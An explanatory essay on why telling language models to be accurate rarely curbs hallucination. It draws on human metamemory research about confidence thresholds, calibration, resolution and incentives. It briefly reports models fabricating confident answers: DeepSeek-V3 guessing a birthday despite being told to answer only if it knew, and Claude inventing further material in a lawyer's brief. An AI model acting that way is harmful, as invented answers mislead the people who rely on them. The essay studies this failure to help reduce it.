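# Why instructing a model to be accurate often fails to change what it knows it knows

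## Knowing, judging that one knows, and deciding to answer

Large language models learn the patterns of a huge body of text, in a stage called pretraining, and can then produce text of their own in reply to a prompt. Developers train them further to hold conversations and answer questions. The models can reproduce an enormous number of facts, but they also make some up in the same confident, fluent tone, and researchers call these falsehoods hallucinations. Hallucinations remain despite many attempts to remove them, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, write that they persist even in state-of-the-art systems. An easy and popular response is to add an accuracy instruction to the prompt, such as a request to be careful, to avoid guessing, or to say "I don't know" when unsure.

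In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), an earlier version of the same paper, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues tried a conditional instruction on DeepSeek-V3, an open-source model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. They asked for Kalai's birthday and added: "If you know, just respond with DD-MM." Despite this explicit condition, the model answered all three times they asked, giving 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. The correct date is in autumn. Three attempts with one model in May 2025 are too few to establish an error rate, and the researchers chose the example because the model fails.

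The same thing happens when more is at stake. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Instead, Claude Just Made Up More Stuff* (2026) describes a Louisiana federal case in which a lawyer had Anthropic's model Claude draft a brief. After a law clerk caught problems in the draft, the lawyer relied on Claude to fix them, and it made up more material.

An accuracy instruction could affect a model's reply in several ways. It could change the candidate answer, meaning the date the model would give if it had to give one. It could change the model's confidence in that date. It could raise the threshold, the confidence above which the model answers. Or it could change only the wording, so that the model still gives 15 June but adds "I believe". An error count alone cannot distinguish these effects, because a model makes fewer errors if it finds better answers or if it simply declines more questions. To tell them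 apart, researchers compare results under forced answering, where the model must answer every question, with results when abstention (declining to answer) is allowed. They also report coverage, the share of questions the model answers.

How much an instruction can improve the candidate answer depends on the question. Kalai and his co-authors also asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", again adding "if you know". Across ten trials, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3. DeepSeek-R1, a sibling model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, spelled the word letter by letter and reached the correct count of one. So a request for care might well improve the answer to a question that a model can work out, if it prompts the model to reason through it. A model cannot work out a birthday, so if it did not learn the date in training, the best that an instruction can achieve is an honest refusal.

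### Monitoring and control

Psychologists had analyzed this problem in people long before. In *Metamemory*, Nelson and Narens (1990) divided the mind into an object-level, which learns and retrieves information, and a meta-level, which keeps a working model of what the object-level is doing. The meta-level receives information about the state of the object-level through monitoring, and starts, continues or stops activity there through control. They compare monitoring to listening to a telephone handset and control to speaking into it. Control alone, however forceful, gives the meta-level no information about the object-level.

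In question answering, monitoring means judging how likely one's own candidate answer is to be right. Control means using that judgement to decide whether to give the answer, withhold it or qualify it. An instruction to be accurate appears to be a request for control, and it presupposes that the model can monitor its answers.

Nelson and Narens describe an experiment by Nelson and Leonesio in which students were told to study each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly. The students then recalled 49 percent of the items, though the instruction was about as strict as it could be. Either they misjudged how well they had learned the items, or they stopped studying despite their doubts, and we can't tell which from the recall score.

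The threshold for answering can change without any change in what a person knows. Nelson and Narens cite studies in which marijuana made people give more wrong answers on recall tests, and one on Mount Everest in which high altitude made them give fewer. In both cases, the number of correct answers stayed the same. They suggest that the rewards and penalties for right and wrong answers could also shift the threshold.

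Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, turned this into a step-by-step model, which they then tested with money at stake. A person retrieves the best available candidate answer, assesses the probability that it is correct, and compares that probability with a criterion (the threshold) that depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. If the assessed probability reaches the criterion, the person gives the answer; otherwise, they say "I don't know".

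The model separates how much someone remembers from how well they can judge which of their memories are correct. Koriat and Goldsmith imagine a witness who has forgotten nearly everything about an event but knows exactly which few details she can trust. If she has to answer every question, she gets most of them wrong. If she can skip questions, her testimony is perfectly accurate and still includes everything she remembers correctly. A second witness remembers just as little but can't tell her correct details from her incorrect ones, so being allowed to skip questions doesn't make her more accurate.

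### Where the threshold should be

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention scores zero. If the chance of being right is *p*, the expected score from answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*.

Abstaining scores zero, so answering pays whenever this quantity is positive. Rearranged, the condition is

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*).

The best confidence threshold for answering is 0.50 when the penalty for a wrong answer is 1, 0.75 when it is 3, and 0.91 when it is 10. Most exams and most tests of language models have no penalty, so the threshold is zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best response under such scoring, because even a wild guess has some chance of earning a point.

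They propose to run the formula the other way round and put the threshold into the prompt. The instruction would name a confidence target *t* and announce a penalty of *t*/(1 − *t*) for each mistake. (For *t* = 0.75 the paper prints a penalty of 2. Its own formula gives 3, and a penalty of 2 belongs to a threshold of 0.67.)

Most accuracy instructions are much vaguer than this. *AA-Omniscience* (2025), a test of factual knowledge across many fields, prompts models to make clear when they do not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This ranks abstaining above a wrong answer but doesn't specify by how much. Any penalty for errors greater than zero fits the wording, so a model that answers at 10 percent confidence and one that answers only at 90 percent could both be complying. "If you know" is even vaguer, since it doesn't specify how sure a model must be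 to count as knowing. When a model keeps answering under such instructions, part of the reason may be that they set no confidence threshold.

### One hundred answers

A confidence threshold can raise accuracy without adding knowledge. Suppose someone has a candidate answer to each of 100 questions and holds 20 of the answers at confidence 0.1, 20 at 0.3, 20 at 0.5, 20 at 0.7 and 20 at 0.9. Suppose first that these figures are exactly right, so that the five groups contain 2, 6, 10, 14 and 18 correct answers respectively. Someone who answers everything gets 50 out of 100 right. Someone who answers only above 0.6 gives 40 answers, of which 32 are right. Accuracy on the questions answered rises from 50 to 80 percent, but 18 correct answers are withheld.

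If confidence has the same spread but carries no information, 10 of the 20 answers at every level are right. The threshold of 0.6 again lets 40 answers through, but only 20 are right. Accuracy is still 50 percent, and the model withholds 30 right answers.

| Threshold | Answers given | Right, if confidence is informative | Right, if confidence is uninformative |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 (50%) |
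| 0.2 | 80 | 48 (60%) | 40 (50%) |
| 0.4 | 60 | 42 (70%) | 30 (50%) |
| 0.6 | 40 | 32 (80%) | 20 (50%) |
| 0.8 | 20 | 18 (90%) | 10 (50%) |

In the informative case, each gain in accuracy loses more right answers than the one before. The first ten percentage points lose 2 right answers, and the next three steps lose 6, 10 and 14. Koriat and Goldsmith found the same pattern in their simulations, where accuracy rose in a straight line with the threshold while the number of right answers fell faster and faster.

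How many questions are worth answering depends on the penalty. At *L* = 1.5, for which the best threshold is 0.6, answering everything scores 50 − 75 = −25, and screening with informative confidence scores 32 − 12 = 20. Screening with uninformative confidence scores 20 − 30 = −10, which beats answering everything only because it involves fewer answers. Answering nothing would score higher still, at zero. At a penalty of 10, answering nothing is best even with informative confidence, since the best group of answers, at 0.9, falls just short of the 0.91 threshold.

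### Resolution and calibration

The two answerers in the table differ in resolution, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Calibration, by contrast, is how closely the stated probabilities match the actual share of right answers. de Bruin, Dunlosky and Cavalcanti (2017), in *Monitoring and regulation of learning in medical education*, illustrate the difference with a student facing an anatomy exam. If she expects 80 percent and scores 80 percent, her calibration (which they call absolute accuracy) is perfect. If she thinks she knows the ligaments of the knee better than the bones of the foot, and her exam results confirm this, her resolution (relative accuracy) is good. She can have either without the other. For example, she may rank all her topics correctly but still expect far too high a mark.

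Deciding which answers to withhold requires resolution, the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. Someone who assigns a confidence of 0.5 to each of 100 answers and gets 50 right is perfectly calibrated, but those ratings are useless for screening because any threshold lets through all the answers or none. Koriat and Goldsmith offer the opposite extreme, a person who assigns 0.41 to every right answer and 0.40 to every wrong one. These ratings are badly calibrated, but a threshold between them removes every error and keeps every right answer.

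Calibration still matters for placing the threshold, because the formula *L*/(1 + *L*) assumes that *p* is the true chance of being right. The person with the 0.41s would never answer at a threshold of 0.6. But an outsider who has checked a sample of the answers can correct this by lowering the threshold or rescaling the numbers. Such rescaling can't supply missing resolution, because it keeps the answers in the same order. An instruction that only makes a model more cautious therefore has limited power. It moves the model down within the same column of the table, but moving from the uninformative column to the informative one takes better monitoring.

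Two measures of resolution recur in the research. Both use all the pairs of one right and one wrong answer. Gamma leaves out pairs with equal confidence. It is the number of pairs in which the right answer has higher confidence, minus the number in which the wrong one does, divided by the total of the two. It runs from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relation between confidence and correctness. Nelson and Narens favour gamma, and Koriat and Helstrup, in *Metacognitive aspects of memory*, describe it as the index in most studies of learners' predictions. The standard measure in machine learning is AUROC, the "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so chance is 0.5. The informative answerer in the table has a gamma of 0.74 and an AUROC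 of 0.82, and the uninformative one has a gamma of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5.

### Where to look for confidence in a model

Researchers can ask a model how sure it is, just as psychologists ask people, and the answer it gives in words or numbers is its verbal confidence. Nelson and Narens treated people's reports about themselves as an instrument, like a telescope, with distortions of its own to measure. That approach suits models at least as well, but with a model, researchers can also look for evidence of confidence beyond what it reports.

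One is the output itself. A model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("DEEPSEEK" might become D, EEP, SEE and K). At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. Multiplying the token probabilities along an answer gives the probability of that exact string. Three different birthdays in three attempts suggest that DeepSeek-V3 had spread its probability over many dates. The measure is imperfect because a model can also spread its probability over several phrasings of a fact it has firmly stored.

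Researchers also look for signs of what a model knows inside the model itself. To compute those probabilities, a model passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers, often thousands of them, called activations. Researchers record the activations on questions for which they already know whether the model answers correctly, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict right or wrong from the activations alone. A typical probe multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability. If the probe does better than chance on new questions, the activations differ between questions the model can answer and those it cannot. Any such difference is a knowledge-boundary signal. Kalai and colleagues cite earlier work that found such signals.

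A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it, because the researcher built the classifier and the model may have no equivalent. Steering tests this more directly. Researchers add a chosen vector (a list of numbers as long as the activations) to the activations while the model runs and observe how the output changes. If pushing the activations along the probe's direction makes the model decline more questions, and a random push of the same size does not, then that direction has some influence on the decision to answer.

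## What incentives for accuracy change in human memory reports

Psychologists often study accuracy by paying people for right answers and charging them for wrong ones. The size of the penalty determines the best confidence threshold for answering, so psychologists can compare that threshold with the one people use.

Studies of memory reports need two scores. *Memory in Naturalistic and Laboratory Contexts* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1994) distinguishes accuracy, the share of reported answers that are right, from quantity, the share of all questions that a person answers correctly. Suppose five people entered a bar. A witness who names three of them and nobody else has an accuracy of 100 percent and a quantity of 60 percent. If she also names someone who wasn't there, her quantity stays the same but her accuracy drops to 75 percent. On a test that requires an answer to every question, the two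 scores are always equal.

Money affects the quantity and accuracy of people's answers differently. Earlier studies cited in Koriat and Goldsmith's 1996 paper found that offering people a bonus for producing as many right answers as possible doesn't increase the number they produce. But in one of Koriat and Goldsmith's own earlier experiments, people who stood to lose all their winnings over a single wrong answer were about 15 percentage points more accurate than people who lost only as much per error as they earned per right answer. A quarter of the first group made no errors, but the group's quantity score was 13 points lower.

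The 1996 model explains the difference by proposing that people give their best candidate answer only if they are sure enough of it. Suppose a student is asked who the first emperor of Rome was, a question from the 1996 experiments, and is 70 percent sure it was Augustus. She would answer if an error loses her as much as a right answer earns, but not if it loses her ten times as much, though she has the same name in mind in both cases.

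A person trying to recall a name can go wrong in four ways. She may retrieve the wrong name, misjudge how likely it is to be right, ignore that judgement when deciding whether to answer, or set a confidence threshold for answering that doesn't suit the payoffs. An incentive might help with any of these, so Koriat and Goldsmith devised a procedure that measures them separately. Researchers have since run a similar experiment on language models.

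### A tenfold penalty

Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, each with a single word or a name as its answer. About half of the students wrote their answers from memory (recall), and the rest chose from five options (recognition). In the first phase, which involved no money, they had to answer every question, even if they were guessing, and rate the probability that each answer was right. Immediately afterwards they retook the test, but could skip questions without penalty. Everyone now earned one shekel for each right answer, but for each wrong answer one group lost one shekel and the other lost ten. Nobody had to pay if they ended up below zero, which may have softened the larger penalty.

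Only 1.1 percent of the answers changed between the two phases, and the changes were as likely to be for the worse as for the better. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a student who has just written down an answer may repeat it. But the result agrees with the studies in which paying for quantity did not increase it.

The larger penalty did change how many answers the students gave:

| | Penalty equal to reward | Penalty ten times the reward |
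|---|---|---|
| Answers given, out of 60 | 30.9 | 26.9 |
| Mean confidence in answers given | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Best threshold in theory | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Estimated threshold | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy (adjusted) | 81.4% | 88.7% |
| Quantity (adjusted) | 44.6% | 39.1% |

The adjustment corrects for a chance difference between the groups. In the first phase, before the penalties began, the students who later faced the tenfold penalty got 57.3 percent of the questions right and the others got 52.5 percent. Without the adjustment, this difference hides the loss in quantity.

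To estimate each student's threshold, Koriat and Goldsmith tested every confidence rating the student had used as a possible cutoff. They predicted that the student would give all answers at or above the cutoff and withhold the rest, and they kept the cutoff that predicted the most decisions correctly. This rule matched 92 percent of the decisions. The estimates are upper limits, because any threshold between the chosen rating and the next lower one the student used would fit equally well. So the threshold estimated at 0.61 may not exceed the ideal 0.50, but the one estimated at 0.84 is below the ideal 0.91. The students facing the tenfold penalty became stricter, but their average accuracy of 88.7 percent was still just below the 90.9 percent needed to break even.

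Confidence predicted which answers the students would give even better than it predicted which answers were right. In the recall group, confidence had a gamma correlation of 0.97 with the decision to answer and 0.87 with correctness. In the recognition group, the figures were 0.93 and 0.68. The students trusted their confidence more than they should have, presumably because they had no better way to judge their answers.

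As in the researchers' simulations, each further gain in accuracy meant losing more right answers relative to its size. In the recall group, the option to skip questions raised accuracy by 64 percent in relative terms and reduced the number of right answers by 19 percent. The tenfold penalty raised accuracy by only another 12 percent and reduced the number of right answers by another 10 percent.

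Children respond to incentives in much the same way. In *The Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy and Informativeness*, Goldsmith and Koriat (2008) describe an experiment that tested children aged 8 to 12 on their memory of a slide show. Their accuracy was 68 percent when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, it was 81 percent with a moderate incentive and 88 percent with a strong one.

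The same review covers two studies that used instructions instead of money. Mulder and Vrij told children aged 4 to 10 that "I don't know" was an acceptable answer, and the children gave fewer wrong answers to questions about events that had never happened. Moston gave similar instructions to children aged 6 to 10, who said "I don't know" more often, but the overall proportion of correct responses didn't change. The type of question may explain the difference. Any definite answer about an event that never happened is wrong, so every extra "I don't know" prevents an error, even if the child skips questions at random. To improve accuracy on ordinary questions, the child has to judge which ones to skip.

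### Deceptive questions

When asked for the capital of Australia, many people confidently say Sydney instead of Canberra. In a second experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith used 30 deceptive questions like this one, 30 standard questions, and 30 that were so hard they seldom brought any answer to mind. Thirty students went through all 90 questions twice from memory, once with the option to skip and once without, and half had the option the first time. The penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one.

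| | Standard | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when answering everything | 27.9% | 11.8% |
| Accuracy when free to skip | 75.0% | 21.0% |
| Quantity when free to skip | 22.3% | 7.6% |
| Gamma, confidence and correctness | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| Gamma, confidence and answering | 0.95 | 0.88 |
| Estimated threshold | 0.68 | 0.63 |

The students used their confidence to decide which answers to give, and they were about as strict with the deceptive questions as with the standard ones. But on the deceptive questions, their confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 32 percent across all their answers, though only 12 percent were right. The answers they chose to give had an average confidence of 67 percent, but only 21 percent were right, far below the 50 percent they needed to break even.

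The deceptive questions were also harder, which alone might have explained the result. To check, Koriat and Goldsmith combined 12 of the standard questions with 18 of the very hard ones, so that students who had to answer everything got only 11.2 percent right, about the same as on the deceptive set. With the option to skip, their accuracy on this mixture rose to 63.0 percent, because they could tell which answers they knew.

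Confidence can mislead partly because people are more confident in answers that come to mind easily. Koriat and Goldsmith cite an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay, who showed people possible answers before a test. Those answers then came to mind more easily, and people became more confident in them whether they were right or wrong. For some questions, confidence may be lower for right answers than for wrong ones. An incentive to be selective would then make people less accurate, because they would withhold right answers more often than wrong ones.

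People also differ in how well they monitor their own accuracy. Goldsmith and Koriat later compared the eight students in the first experiment's recall group with the highest gamma between confidence and correctness (0.95 on average) with the eight lowest (0.75). The two groups did almost equally well when they had to answer every question. Under the tenfold penalty, the poor monitors would have earned the most with a threshold of 1.0, answering only when they were certain. Their actual threshold averaged 0.57, and they earned 29 points less than they could have. The good monitors would have done best with a threshold of 0.63. They used 0.77 and earned only 5 points less than they could have. Each average comes from just a few students, but in this sample the poor monitors used a more lenient threshold than the good monitors, although they needed a stricter one.

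### Confidence before and after the incentive

In the first experiment, Koriat and Goldsmith collected the confidence ratings before they introduced the penalties, so the penalties can't have affected the ratings. This makes the ratings a fixed scale for measuring the threshold, but it also means the experiment doesn't test whether a penalty makes people better at judging their answers. Testing that would require ratings made under different incentives, or payment for accurate ratings. In *Reducing cheap talk?*, Bröder, Navarro-Báez and Undorf (2025) paid people for accurate predictions of what they would recall.

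The penalties could also have changed the students' confidence after they had given their ratings. A student who learns that an error will cost her ten shekels may start to doubt all her answers. If her confidence in every answer drops by the same amount and her threshold stays the same, she skips the same questions she would have skipped if her threshold had risen by that amount, so we can't tell from her decisions alone which one changed. A higher threshold seems more likely, because the new penalty gave her a reason to be stricter but no reason to think her answers were worse.

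People may also become more selective if they rate their confidence first. In the second experiment, students who began with the forced phase, in which they rated every answer, had an average threshold of 0.75, compared with 0.56 for those who began with the free phase. The difference was statistically significant only for the deceptive questions.

### Higham's signal-detection alternative

Higham (2007), in *No Special K!*, proposed a different way to analyze decisions to answer or withhold, using signal detection theory, which describes how an observer distinguishes a signal from background noise. Here the signal is a right candidate answer and the noise is a wrong one. Each candidate feels correct to some degree, and this feeling is usually stronger for right answers, so right and wrong answers form two overlapping bell curves on a scale of how correct they feel. A person sets a criterion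 on this scale and gives every answer above it.

Arnold, Higham and Martín-Luengo (2013), in *A Little Bias Goes a Long Way*, explain that the method needs only two proportions. The hit rate is the share of a person's right candidates that she reports, and the false-alarm rate is the share of her wrong candidates that she reports. The distance between the two curves, called *d′*, then measures resolution:

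*d′* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate),

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve.

The person with informative confidence has 100 candidate answers, of which 50 are right and 50 wrong. With a threshold of 0.4, she gives 42 of the right answers and 18 of the wrong ones. Her hit rate is 0.84, her false-alarm rate is 0.36, and *d′* is 1.35. If she raises the threshold to 0.6, she gives 32 right answers and 8 wrong ones. Both rates fall, to 0.64 and 0.16, but *d′* is still 1.35, so she reports less without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The person whose confidence is uninformative gives 20 right and 20 wrong answers at the 0.6 threshold, so her *d′* is zero.

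This method separates resolution from the threshold without asking anyone for a confidence rating, but it assumes people act on their confidence. Someone who judges her answers well but ignores those judgements would get the same low *d′* as someone who judges them badly. Goldsmith and Koriat measure the link between confidence and the decision separately, so their method can distinguish these two people.

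Goldsmith (2011) explains in *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures?* that the two approaches also treat overconfidence differently. He and Koriat consider it a fault in monitoring, whereas Higham's method counts it as part of the tendency to answer. If a student becomes less sure of everything and so skips more questions, Higham's measures indicate a stricter criterion. The confidence ratings would correctly show that her confidence fell while her threshold for answering stayed the same.

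Ratings can also mislead when people change how they use the numbers. Suppose a student gives the same answers and feels as sure as before, but now writes "60 percent" where she used to write "80 percent". Koriat and Goldsmith's method would find a lower threshold, even though hers hasn't changed. Higham therefore recommended estimating thresholds from ratings only when the experimental change comes after people have rated their answers. Goldsmith replied that Higham's own measures would need the same restriction, since otherwise a change in confidence could be mistaken for a change in the criterion. The tenfold-penalty experiment meets this condition, although people may have come to doubt some answers after rating them.

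The dispute matters more for another of Higham's experiments, in which some participants were told whether their answers were right. Higham thought this feedback changed how they used the confidence scale. Goldsmith thought it more likely that the feedback made them less sure of their answers, and that they lowered their confidence threshold for answering so they could still answer a reasonable number of questions. Some of the data needed to decide between these explanations were unavailable.

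Higham used questions from the SAT, an American college admissions test, with a penalty of either 0.25 or 4 points per error. On a five-option question, the 0.25 penalty cancels out blind guessing, because a guess earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 0.25 = 0 points on average. This reasoning assumes that a student either knows the answer or picks at random. Higham found that this assumption didn't fit the results. A model in which the evidence for an answer varies by degrees described them better. If so, there is no natural boundary between knowing and guessing, and people have to decide how much evidence they need before they answer.

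People often set the wrong threshold for deciding whether to answer. Arnold and colleagues describe an earlier classroom study in which students left 25 percent of exam questions unanswered, when leaving 10 percent would have given them the highest scores. They were still too cautious after three exams, even though they had got the earlier ones back with the correct answers. They also earned a small bonus for correct answers they had withheld, which may have encouraged caution. In three new experiments, Arnold and colleagues calculated each person's best omission rate after a test, told them what it was, and had them change which answers they submitted until they matched it. Scores improved even though people could not change the answers themselves. In the last experiment, people also scored better on a second test and were more likely to choose the best rate on a third, without further feedback.

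The classroom students, who faced penalties of between a third and half a point, were too cautious, while the Haifa students who faced a tenfold penalty were not cautious enough. Perhaps people adjust their thresholds less than they should given the payoffs, but the two tests differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Vaguer answers

In ordinary life, people can also give a less precise answer. A witness who doesn't remember that an accident happened at 6:13 may still be sure that it was between 6:00 and 6:30. Likewise, "in the autumn" would have been a correct answer to the question about Kalai's birthday, but the prompt asked for a day and a month.

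Goldsmith and Koriat describe experiments in which people gave two answers to each question about a number or date, one narrow and one wide. For example, they gave a 3-year range and a 10-year range for the year Boris Becker last won Wimbledon. They then imagined being expert witnesses before a government committee and chose which of the two answers to submit. They chose the narrow one about 40 percent of the time. The narrow answers they submitted were right about half the time, while those they rejected were right about 20 percent of the time. Their overall accuracy was about 60 percent, compared with 30 percent if they had submitted only narrow answers and 75 percent if they had submitted only wide ones.

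Goldsmith and Koriat considered two explanations of how people choose between a narrow answer and a wide one. People might weigh each answer's chance of being right against how useful it would be, and pick the best combination. Or they might simply give the narrowest answer that passes their confidence threshold. The results support the second explanation. Confidence in the narrow answer had a much stronger influence on the choice, and greater confidence in the wide answer made people slightly less likely to choose it, whereas weighing both answers should have made them more likely to. The threshold also dropped as the reward for a narrow answer rose. When a right narrow answer earned twice as much as a right wide one, people gave the narrow answer if they were at least 74 percent sure of it. When it earned five times as much, they needed to be only 58 percent sure.

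In another experiment, people could give a narrow answer, a wide answer, or neither. They gave the wide answer if their confidence in the narrow one was below 0.83, and neither if their confidence in the wide one was also below 0.83. With a stronger incentive to give precise answers, both thresholds fell to 0.71. So people seem to use the same threshold for both decisions, although Goldsmith and Koriat note that Weber and Brewer got somewhat different estimates for the two thresholds.

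A constant threshold doesn't guarantee constant accuracy. People who read a story chose the wide answer 43 percent of the time immediately afterwards and 75 percent a week later. Their threshold stayed at around 0.80 throughout, but their accuracy was well below 80 percent on the delayed tests. Their memory for details had faded faster than their confidence, so their overconfidence in the narrow answers doubled from 16 to 32 percentage points within a day.

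When Goldsmith and Koriat let people answer with ranges as wide as they liked, people still said "I don't know" 18 percent of the time. Asked afterwards for a range they were completely sure of, they gave ranges about half as wide as those of people who had read the story with the numbers blacked out, so they had remembered something useful but not reported it. Goldsmith and Koriat conclude that people give an answer only if it is informative enough as well as likely enough to be right, which rules out answers like "Benny drank between 0 and 15 beers" that are likely to be right but tell the listener almost nothing.

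These two requirements conflict when someone knows too little to meet both. People then tend to say "I don't know" if they can. Ackerman and Goldsmith found that when people have to answer, they often give a precise answer they doubt instead of a vague one they trust. Goldsmith and Koriat suggest they do this because a uselessly vague answer can bring immediate ridicule, while a wrong one is usually discovered later, if at all.

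## When people cannot monitor better, or do not act on what they monitor

Koriat and Goldsmith's experiments did not settle whether money makes people better judges of their own memory. Bröder and colleagues tested this by paying people for the accuracy of their judgements.

### Paying for better judgement

In each of two experiments, with 128 and 129 participants, people studied 60 German nouns for three seconds each. After each word, they typed the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that they would recall it later. After three minutes on an unrelated task, they had five minutes to type all the words they could remember. About half of the participants also earned money for their predictions. They gained up to 5 cents for a prediction in the right direction and lost up to 5 cents for one in the wrong direction, with more at stake the closer the prediction was to 0 or 100.

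People who are paid to predict their own behaviour can game the payment. Someone could memorize six words, predict 100 percent for those and 0 percent for the other 54, and get a perfect prediction score. To prevent this, the researchers paid everyone for recall, with 5 cents for the first word, 6 for the second, 7 for the third and so on. From the second word on, recalling a word always earned more than a wrong prediction about it could cost.

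In other studies, too, a change in memory could look like better judgement. *Responsible remembering* (Murphy, 2024) describes an experiment by McGillivray and Castel in which people bet points on whether they would recall each word. They learned to bet strategically and to remember the most valuable words. But they may have put more effort into studying the words they bet on, which would make their bets more accurate even if their judgement had not improved.

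With the trick ruled out, payment did little for judgement:

| | Experiment 1, predictions unpaid | Experiment 1, predictions paid | Experiment 2, predictions unpaid | Experiment 2, predictions paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average prediction | 38% | 50% | 44% | 53% |
| Overconfidence, in percentage points | 0.5 | 14 | 1 | 9 |
| Gamma, prediction and recall | 0.35 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.38 |

People who weren't paid for their predictions were almost perfectly calibrated on average. Those who were paid expected to recall about 10 percentage points more, but recalled no more than the others. Their resolution was better in the first experiment, with a gamma of 0.46 compared with 0.35 for the unpaid group. This means that among pairs of one recalled and one forgotten word with different predictions, the recalled word had the higher prediction in about 73 percent of pairs for the paid group and 68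 percent for the unpaid group. In the second experiment the gain was much smaller and could easily have been chance.

The second experiment also showed the words in four sizes of type. People expect to remember large print better, although size has little or no effect on recall. If they make this mistake because they aren't thinking hard, or because they assume the experimenter wants them to notice the print, then money should reduce it, but it had no significant effect.

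One weakness is that the payment rule rewards exaggeration. Suppose a woman thinks she has a 70 percent chance of recalling a word. If she enters 70, she wins or loses 2 cents, and her expected gain is 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.8 cents. If she enters 100, she wins or loses 5 cents, and her expected gain is 2 cents. Bröder and colleagues acknowledge this and chose the rule because people find the alternatives hard to understand. But she also maximizes her expected gain by entering 0 for any word she will probably forget, and people forgot more than half of the words. So the rule doesn't obviously explain why the predictions went up.

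A better explanation may be that the chance of winning money puts people in an optimistic mood. Bröder and colleagues cite experiments in which Lebreton and others asked people to make a simple visual judgement and then rate their confidence in it. The prospect of a gain increased confidence, and the prospect of a loss reduced it. Incentives also improved resolution slightly, but Bröder and colleagues add that a later study with the same task did not replicate the improvement.

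That study, *Metacognition and the effect of incentive motivation in two compulsive disorders* (Hoven, de Boer and colleagues, 2022), tested 27 people with gambling disorder, 28 with obsessive-compulsive disorder and 55 healthy people. They saw two striped patches for a fraction of a second and chose the one with more contrast. They learned whether they stood to win points, lose points or neither only after choosing, so the stakes couldn't affect the choice. Confidence was about 3 points higher with a possible gain than with a possible loss, but resolution was the same throughout. *Motivational signals disrupt metacognitive signals in the human ventromedial prefrontal cortex* (Hoven, Brunner and colleagues, 2022), a brain-imaging study of 32 people, also found no effect on resolution. Twenty-five of the healthy people took part in both studies.

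This probably doesn't count as a failed replication, because both studies gave points for correct choices, whereas Lebreton's main version of the task paid for accurate confidence ratings. The imaging study followed a simpler version from Lebreton's paper that paid for correct choices, and its report describes the missing effect on resolution as a successful replication. So paying for accurate confidence ratings may still help a little with visual judgements, even though the evidence for memory is weak.

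The 5-cent reward may have been too small to make people try, but a much larger one might not have improved accuracy much. Bröder and colleagues cite a study by Enke and others that offered people in Kenya roughly a month's income for avoiding well-known errors of reasoning. The participants took longer over the problems but were only marginally more accurate. Although the study tested reasoning rather than memory judgements, it suggests that small stakes aren't the main obstacle, since more effort helps only if people have a useful way to apply it.

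### Confidence as an inference from cues

Koriat and Helstrup favour the view that people cannot directly inspect how strong a memory is, and instead infer what they know from cues, such as how familiar a question sounds, how quickly an answer comes to mind and how much related information comes with it. People usually don't notice themselves making this inference and just feel that they know. Under the alternative, which Koriat and Helstrup call the direct-access theory, people can inspect a memory's strength, so more effort would help if they were doing so carelessly.

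The best evidence for the cue-based account comes from cases in which the cues mislead people about what they will remember. Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz asked people questions, then had them predict whether they would later recall each answer without the question. The faster people had found an answer, the more confident they were of recalling it, but they were actually less likely to. Koriat had people study a nonsense string of letters, recall as many letters as they could and estimate their chance of recognizing the full string. Their estimates rose with the number of letters they produced, whether or not the letters were right.

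Such cues usually work well because most of what comes to mind is correct. On deceptive questions, such as the one about Australia's capital, most of it is wrong. Koriat found that when people failed to recall the answer to a deceptive question, the more strongly they felt they knew it, the less likely they were to recognize it afterwards. However carefully they examined that feeling, it would still lead them to the wrong answer.

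People can also have relevant knowledge and fail to use it. In a study by Koriat, Bjork and others, people learned pairs of words and predicted how well they would recall them immediately, the next day or a week later. Their predictions were the same for all three delays, although actual recall fell sharply. But a different group, asked how many words learners would remember after each delay, gave estimates that closely matched the real results. People know that memories fade, but they seem to judge each word by how easily they can process it now, which doesn't depend on when the test is. Bröder and colleagues describe a version of the study in which people were paid for accuracy but still didn't adjust their predictions for whether the test was in ten minutes or a week.

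Koriat and Helstrup describe two procedures that do improve people's judgements of their own memory. One is to study and be tested on the same list several times. The other is to delay the judgement. If people rate their memory for a word pair straight after studying it, they can still recall nearly every answer, so they learn very little from how easily it comes to mind. If they rate it a few items later and see only the first word, they have to try to retrieve the second, much as they will in the test, and their predictions are considerably more accurate. Both procedures give people better evidence to judge from, which asking them to judge more carefully doesn't do.

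### Warnings about false memories

Warnings are closer to an accuracy instruction than payments are, and psychologists have studied them extensively using a memory illusion. People hear a list of related words, such as "bed", "tired" and "wake", that leaves out the word linking them, "sleep". On a later test, many people say they heard "sleep". According to *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes*, people sometimes accept the missing word as often as words that were on the list.

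The illusion is hard for people to detect because their false memories can include vivid detail, which is normally a good sign that a memory is real. Kimball and Bjork (2002) report that people who wrongly recognize the missing word often claim to remember something about hearing it, such as the speaker's voice or what they were thinking at the time. They do this about as often as for words they did hear.

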